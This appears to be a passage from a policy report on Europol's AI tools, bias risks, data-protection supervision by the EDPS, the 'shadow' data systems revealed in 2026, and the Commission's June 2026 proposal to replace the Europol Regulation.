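The Hub's AI projects have included work on automated systems for screening travellers and visa applicants, and a set of accountability principles for police and border agencies. In spring 2024 it created an AI "cluster", or working group, which met in The Hague that April to hear about new tools, the EU's AI Act and ways of dealing with bias. The cluster does not publish its agendas or minutes, and Statewatch obtained papers from it only through access requests. The Hub has repeatedly asked for more money and for staff from its member agencies, apparently without success, so its plans show what officials want but not necessarily what they can currently deliver.

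National police forces influence the Innovation Lab through the European Clearing Board, which the heads of Europol's national units set up in 2020. Each participating country sends a representative. The Board can create groups to develop particular tools or to promote police views on policy. Its Strategic Group on AI, which France and the Netherlands led jointly in 2023, met at least 19 times while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The Act was on the agenda at all but one of those meetings.

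An Innovation Hub paper says this group "triggered important changes in the Council position", including exceptions for law enforcement. Statewatch could not verify this. The agendas show a sustained effort to influence the law, but governments had their own reasons for wanting police exceptions, and a lobby group has an interest in exaggerating its success.

Jones and Lanneau argue that the Act, adopted in 2024, leaves large gaps. It permits secrecy about the testing and use of security AI, lets providers assess for themselves whether some systems fall outside the rules for high-risk AI, and exempts the EU's large shared databases until 2030. That exemption matters more for border and visa systems than for models that Europol builds. The EDPS said in its annual report that it was preparing for the rules on high-risk systems to apply from August 2026.

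### Would the models reproduce biased policing?

In its response to the Commission's plans for a new Europol law, the digital rights network EDRi (2025) argued that Europol depends on data supplied by police forces and "carrying the legacy of their racist policing practices". EDRi was writing about Europol's work in general, but the problem could get worse when software learns from the data.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police search people in one three times as often. They will record roughly three times as many dealers there. A model trained on those records may learn to treat the local dialect or street names as signs of dealing. If police follow its suggestions, they will make more arrests in the same neighbourhood, and those arrests will seem to confirm that the model was right.

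Engineers try to correct such problems by "debiasing", which means adjusting the data or the model. This can work well when the fault is technical. If a face recognition model was trained on too few dark-skinned faces, its developers can add more. But they cannot add data on the dealers whom police never searched for in the other neighbourhood, because nobody recorded them. Jones and Lanneau cite the researchers Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, who object that debiasing "squeezes complex socio-technical problems into the domain of design".

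The argument is persuasive for models that rank people or select messages, but much less so for software that removes road noise. It also doesn't show whether the models would do worse than Europol's analysts, who work from the same police files and have prejudices of their own, and nobody has published a comparison.

Europol's main safeguard is that its staff check what the software produces. For the EncroChat plan, this would have protected people whose messages a model wrongly selected, since an analyst would have read them. It would have done less to catch messages the model wrongly rejected, including any that might have cleared a suspect. Analysts would find those only if they also read a sample of the rejected messages. But they could never read all 60 million messages, and the realistic alternative to a model is usually a keyword search or another crude filter, which also misses relevant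 messages.

The Hub's accountability principles, known as AP4AI, are meant to provide a further check. They come with an online questionnaire, the compliance checker, which helps police forces assess whether a technology meets the principles and the AI Act. The principles are public, but only law enforcement authorities can use the checker. Statewatch regards this as self-regulation and fears that police will use it to argue against outside scrutiny. Filling in the questionnaire can still help a police force notice a problem before it buys a system, but the public cannot tell from it whether the force answered honestly.

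There is little direct evidence of how often Europol's tools make mistakes. The best available figures concern EU CARES, a system Europol introduced in October 2023 to handle reports of child sexual abuse material from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It downloads the reports, compares them with Europol's files and forwards them to national police. Computer Weekly calls it Europol's first in-house AI model, though none of these steps necessarily requires machine learning. Europol recognised in its own assessment that an incorrect report or match could wrongly identify someone as owning or distributing abuse material. The EDPS found that Europol had still not fully assessed the risks of automating the process, and Europol agreed to mark doubtful data as "unconfirmed" and to improve its handling of withdrawn reports.

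By January 2025 EU CARES had delivered 780,000 referrals. Computer Weekly could not establish how many were false or redundant, but it obtained a figure from Germany, whose federal police receive reports directly from the American centre. The police received 205,728 reports in 2024, of which 48.3 per cent were not relevant under criminal law. Those reports never passed through Europol's system, so the figure does not measure errors in its software. It suggests, however, that many of the reports Europol forwards may concern people who have committed no crime.

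## Who supervises Europol, and what the 2026 proposal would change

In 2021 the EDPS rejected Europol's argument that its EncroChat models needed no prior consultation. The 2022 amendments made that kind of argument easier for Europol to win by raising the level of risk at which it must consult the EDPS.

### When Europol must consult the EDPS

The EDPS (2022) set out the earlier rule in an opinion on a pilot project for an index of police records. Europol had to consult the EDPS about any new type of processing that involved sensitive data, such as information on health or political opinions, or that presented "specific risks" to people's rights, particularly by using new technology.

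Since June 2022, Europol has had to consult its supervisor about new processing only if it would involve a "high risk", and Europol itself makes that assessment. Under the old rule, a tool that sorts files on violent extremists by ideology, for example, would have required a consultation because it uses data on political opinions. Now Europol can start using such a tool without a consultation if its own impact assessment concludes that the risk is not high.

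Once Europol asks, the EDPS has six weeks to answer and can extend this by a month. In urgent cases, such as an immediate threat of a serious crime, Europol may start processing before the EDPS answers. It must then adjust the processing to any advice it receives.

An urgent procedure is reasonable because police cannot wait ten weeks if a seized phone might show where kidnappers are holding a child. Leaving the assessment of risk to Europol is harder to defend, given its record. The EDPS (2022) told parliamentarians in October of that year that it kept finding deficiencies in how Europol assessed risks and documented the results, which concerned it because the new rules relied more heavily on those assessments. Europol did consult the EDPS about NeoFace Watch in 2023 and about new machine learning models in 2025, so the duty to consult still has some effect. However, those cases do not show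 how many projects Europol judged to be low-risk and never submitted.

In return, lawmakers gave the EDPS its new enforcement powers, including fines. This strengthened supervision, because Europol has more reason to follow advice from an authority that can later stop the processing.

### The Fundamental Rights Officer and the parliamentarians

In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (2022), the European Parliament and Council wrote that stronger safeguards and more accountability should balance Europol's new powers. One addition was a Fundamental Rights Officer, who advises Europol's staff, monitors whether the agency respects fundamental rights and reports possible violations to the executive director.

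The border agency Frontex has an officer with the same title who reports to its management board. The difference matters when the executive director is responsible for the problem. If Europol's director approved a research project that discriminated against Roma, for example, the officer would have to report it to the director. Frontex's officer could take a similar complaint to the board, which is above the director.

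The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, made up of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and national parliaments, monitors Europol from outside. Since 2022 it has been able to ask how Europol trained, tested and validated its algorithms. The answers could give it the kind of detail about actual models that Europol withheld from Statewatch. But the group's conclusions do not bind Europol, so if the answers worry its members, they can question the executive director in public or press for a change in the law, but they cannot stop Europol from using a model.

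### Rules adopted without the EDPS

Lawmakers left many details of the 2022 rules on large datasets to Europol's Management Board, where the member states and the Commission sit. The EDPS wanted the Board to set these details so as to limit the effect on people with no established link to crime, according to SCL's *EDPS says that amended Europol Regulation weakens data protection supervision*, a summary for technology lawyers. The Board had to consult the EDPS first, but in June 2022 it adopted its decisions without doing so.

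The EDPS (2022) complained about the lack of formal consultation in a letter to the European Parliament on 12 September. Three days later it received four draft decisions for its opinion. In its reply of 17 November, the EDPS (2022) raised "important concerns", especially about Article 18a, which lets Europol keep investigative data on people who fit no category. It regarded this article as an exception to the general rule and wanted the Board to interpret it narrowly. In the invented case of the French server, Europol could then keep the messages of the 9,800 uninvolved people only if the investigation needed them.

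The late consultation dealt with the procedural breach nearly five months after the amendments took effect. The EDPS could only advise on the content, not veto it.

### The shadow data systems

In May 2026 Computer Weekly, the Greek outlet Solomon and the German newsroom Correctiv published an investigation into what they called Europol's "shadow" systems. They relied on internal documents and the accounts of former officials.

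The largest system was the Computer Forensic Network. Correctiv's *They protect the law while breaking it* links its growth to the Paris attacks of November 2015, in which terrorists killed 130 people. National police forces began sending Europol large volumes of phone records, police reports and travel information, and expected it to find leads. Former officials told the journalists that by 2019 the network held about 2,000 terabytes, "almost 420 times" as much as the official criminal databases, according to Agence Europe's *Europol accused of exploiting secret databases in breach of European privacy laws*. Copies of whole computers take up far more space than database entries, so the difference in size is a poor guide to how many more people were in the network.

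The network was not entirely hidden from the EDPS either, since Europol disclosed it in 2019 as part of the "big data challenge" that led to the deletion order. The evidence of poor security is stronger. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reports that internal monitoring documents described poor password management and inadequate records of what administrators did and who looked at sensitive data. Europol might have been unable to prove it if an employee had looked up a former partner's phone records.

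The journalists also described the Pressure Cooker, a tool Europol used to analyse open-source information from the internet. heise online's *Pressure Cooker* recounts an internal message from October 2022 in which an employee warned managers of an "irregular situation". Operational units were working on the system without IT control, and staff feared that Wiewiórowski might find out about it. Europol's IT department had reportedly urged managers several times to shut it down. The message is good evidence that some staff knew the system was irregular, but one employee's warning cannot show that managers had decided to hide it.

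Europol rejected the allegations and said they misrepresented its operations and the law. It told reporters that it had itself brought the compliance of its IT systems to the EDPS's attention and was adding safeguards as it moved to a new forensic environment. The early disclosure of the Computer Forensic Network supports part of this defence, but it does not explain the warning about the Pressure Cooker.

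The EDPS had monitored Europol's handling of the Computer Forensic Network for several years. Agence Europe reports that it ended this monitoring in February 2026, although Europol had still not carried out 15 important security recommendations. This gives some support to Statewatch's concern about weak supervision, but a narrower duty of prior consultation does not explain why serious faults remained. The EDPS already knew about the system and could have pressed harder with its existing powers, which included ordering compliance.

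In response to the revelations, nineteen MEPs wrote to the European Commission about "systematic governance" failures at Europol and Frontex, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol’s shadow IT*. Front-Lex's July complaint, also a response to the revelations, seeks a ban on such systems and was still ongoing in September, according to Lanneau.

On 6 November Oren reported that the EDPS had begun a fact-finding investigation into the Computer Forensic Network and the Pressure Cooker. The EDPS confirmed that it was examining the evidence to decide whether to take further action. It had not found any new violations by Europol.

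### What the Commission proposed in June 2026

In 2025, Parliament and the Council amended the Europol Regulation to strengthen the agency's work against migrant smuggling and human trafficking. The EDPS (2024) had warned that exemptions in the draft should not lead to "systematic, massive or structural" transfers of data outside the EU. The Commission considered the 2025 amendment too limited, and on 24 June 2026 it proposed replacing the whole Regulation.

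In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Commission mainly argues that criminals now organise across borders from the start, while police information remains scattered among national systems. It adds that criminals use AI and sophisticated digital infrastructure that no member state can match alone. It cites an evaluation that found Europol's mandate no longer fitted the scale of the problem.

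In 2020, Statewatch asked for an independent evaluation before any reform. The Commission carried out this evaluation itself, together with the impact assessment for its own proposal. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave the draft a "positive with reservations" opinion. The Commission has offered more evidence than lawmakers had in 2022, but it was assessing the need for powers it wanted.

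The proposal would make information in national police systems "systematically" available to Europol. In the earlier case of the jewellery robberies, Belgian police chose to send Europol a phone number and a number plate. With automatic sharing, Europol could receive both soon after an officer entered them in a national case file, and Dutch police might learn of the link days earlier. But a person who decides what to send can also notice that a witness's details don't need to be included. Lanneau quotes the Commission's aim to "eliminate the need for manual handling of data", which would reduce paperwork but also remove some of those opportunities.

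Investigators from several countries would work on common cases in a Police Shared Data Space, supported by a secure cloud system. According to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation*, a summary of the proposal, former Europol staff would run support offices in the member states. The summary puts the additional cost at about €1.053 billion for the EU and €590 million for member states over the first seven years. The Commission foresees no extra spending on governance because it expects to simplify procedures. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*, reports that the plan would also double Europol's staff.

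Europol would also become a technology hub. It would identify what equipment and software police forces need, help them invest in joint research, and make the resulting tools available through the shared data space. This goes well beyond the existing tool repository. Small police forces could get good tools they would never have developed themselves, such as a program for clearing noise from recordings, but a face-matching tool with an undetected bias could spread just as quickly.

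### How far the criticisms hold up

Lanneau argues that the proposal would let Europol go "fishing for data" on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether the data was relevant. He writes that the present law does not allow Europol to collect data indiscriminately and filter it later.

The contrast is too sharp, because Europol can already take up to six months to decide whether incoming data is relevant, and then up to three years to categorise the people in it. But according to the preamble to the 2022 amendments, Europol should begin categorising people only after establishing that the data is relevant and necessary. It should then compare the data with what it already holds, "without further analysing" it.

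The EDPS made a more precise objection in Opinion 18/2026, published in August. Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reports that it warned Europol could process data on people with no established link to an investigation for an extended and unspecified period. If Europol received the French server under such a rule, it might have no deadline for deciding what to do with the messages of the 9,800 uninvolved people. The EDPS supported the aim of strengthening Europol, but asked for stricter limits on purposes and retention, and clear criteria for when processing is necessary. Wiewiórowski said the proposal "must provide robust safeguards and real oversight".

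Lanneau also objects that Europol would gain access to research money, including Horizon Europe, a €175 billion fund for 2028 to 2034. According to the 2022 preamble, Europol's access is currently restricted because it helps the Commission choose research themes and should not receive money from a programme it helped to draw up. Otherwise it could recommend more research on voice recognition and then apply for the grant. Europol needs money to develop tools, but lawmakers would have to separate these roles to avoid a conflict of interest.

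EDRi's criticism of the supervision changes also needs some correction. In *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight*, EDRi objects that Europol could begin sensitive processing without the EDPS's approval if it considers the work "urgent and necessary", or if the EDPS does not answer within two months. However, the EDPS gives an opinion in these cases, which is weaker than an approval, and an urgent procedure has existed since 2022. Two months is also longer than the current six-week deadline, though shorter than the current maximum with an extension. The important question is whether the proposal would allow urgent processing in more situations than the current rules do.

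EDRi argues that Europol's Data Protection Officer, who monitors the agency's compliance with data protection law from the inside, would take over some of the EDPS's role when Europol departs from its normal legal framework. This would move some supervision inside Europol. An internal officer can respond quickly and knows the systems well, but is a poor substitute for an outside authority when Europol's own managers are at fault. Staff raised the alarm internally about the Pressure Cooker, but the system became public only through journalists.

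A companion proposal would set common rules for data protection officers at EU police and justice agencies and bring together the EDPS's powers. The European Commission points out that these powers currently differ between the agencies' founding laws. The EDPS called for stronger supervision and enforcement in its opinion on this proposal, according to IDPC's *A coherent data protection framework for EU Justice and Home Affairs agencies* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The effect on supervision will depend on both laws, since the EDPS can make little use of a power it gains under one if the other keeps it from learning about the processing.

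EDRi also argues that the proposal lowers the threshold for using biometric data, such as face images, to identify people on Europol's analytical platform, and that this is contrary to the case law of the Court of Justice. The EDPS could not judge whether several planned uses of NeoFace Watch met the existing threshold. A lower one would make it easier to approve such uses on incomplete information.

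### Would Europol become a police force?

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, wants Europol to become a "truly operational police agency". Lanneau sees this as a departure from Europol's role under the EU treaties, which is to help national police forces cooperate. Member states have been reluctant to move away from that role. The treaties require Europol to carry out any operational action in agreement with the national authorities concerned, and only those authorities may use coercive measures such as arrests. Under the 2022 amendments, Europol staff may attend searches and other investigative measures if a member state asks, but may not carry them out.

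The Commission keeps to this division in its stated aims. It describes Europol as supporting national investigations "at an earlier stage" and cites European police chiefs who want an agency that multiplies their own forces' strength. In any case, an ordinary regulation could not override the treaty limits. But Europol could gain a great deal of influence over investigations without making an arrest. If its software receives national files automatically and picks out the links worth pursuing, Europol will help to decide whom national police investigate.

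### The negotiations in December 2026

Parliament and the Council must agree on the text before it can become law, and they were still negotiating in early December 2026. In July, the Council was preparing its first-reading position, according to the latest update to *New Europol Regulation* (2026) on the legislative tracker BILL. BILL's *Protection of individuals with regard to the processing of operational personal data* (2026) listed the companion proposal at the same stage in November.

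In Parliament, the centre-right EPP Group supports a stronger Europol, while the MEPs who wrote to the Commission want action on the shadow systems. The EDPS has an unusually strong reason to influence the text now, because the Court of Justice's dismissal of its case in November leaves it little prospect of challenging the new Regulation in court once lawmakers adopt it. Until then, the 2016 Regulation, as amended in 2022 and 2025, remains in force.
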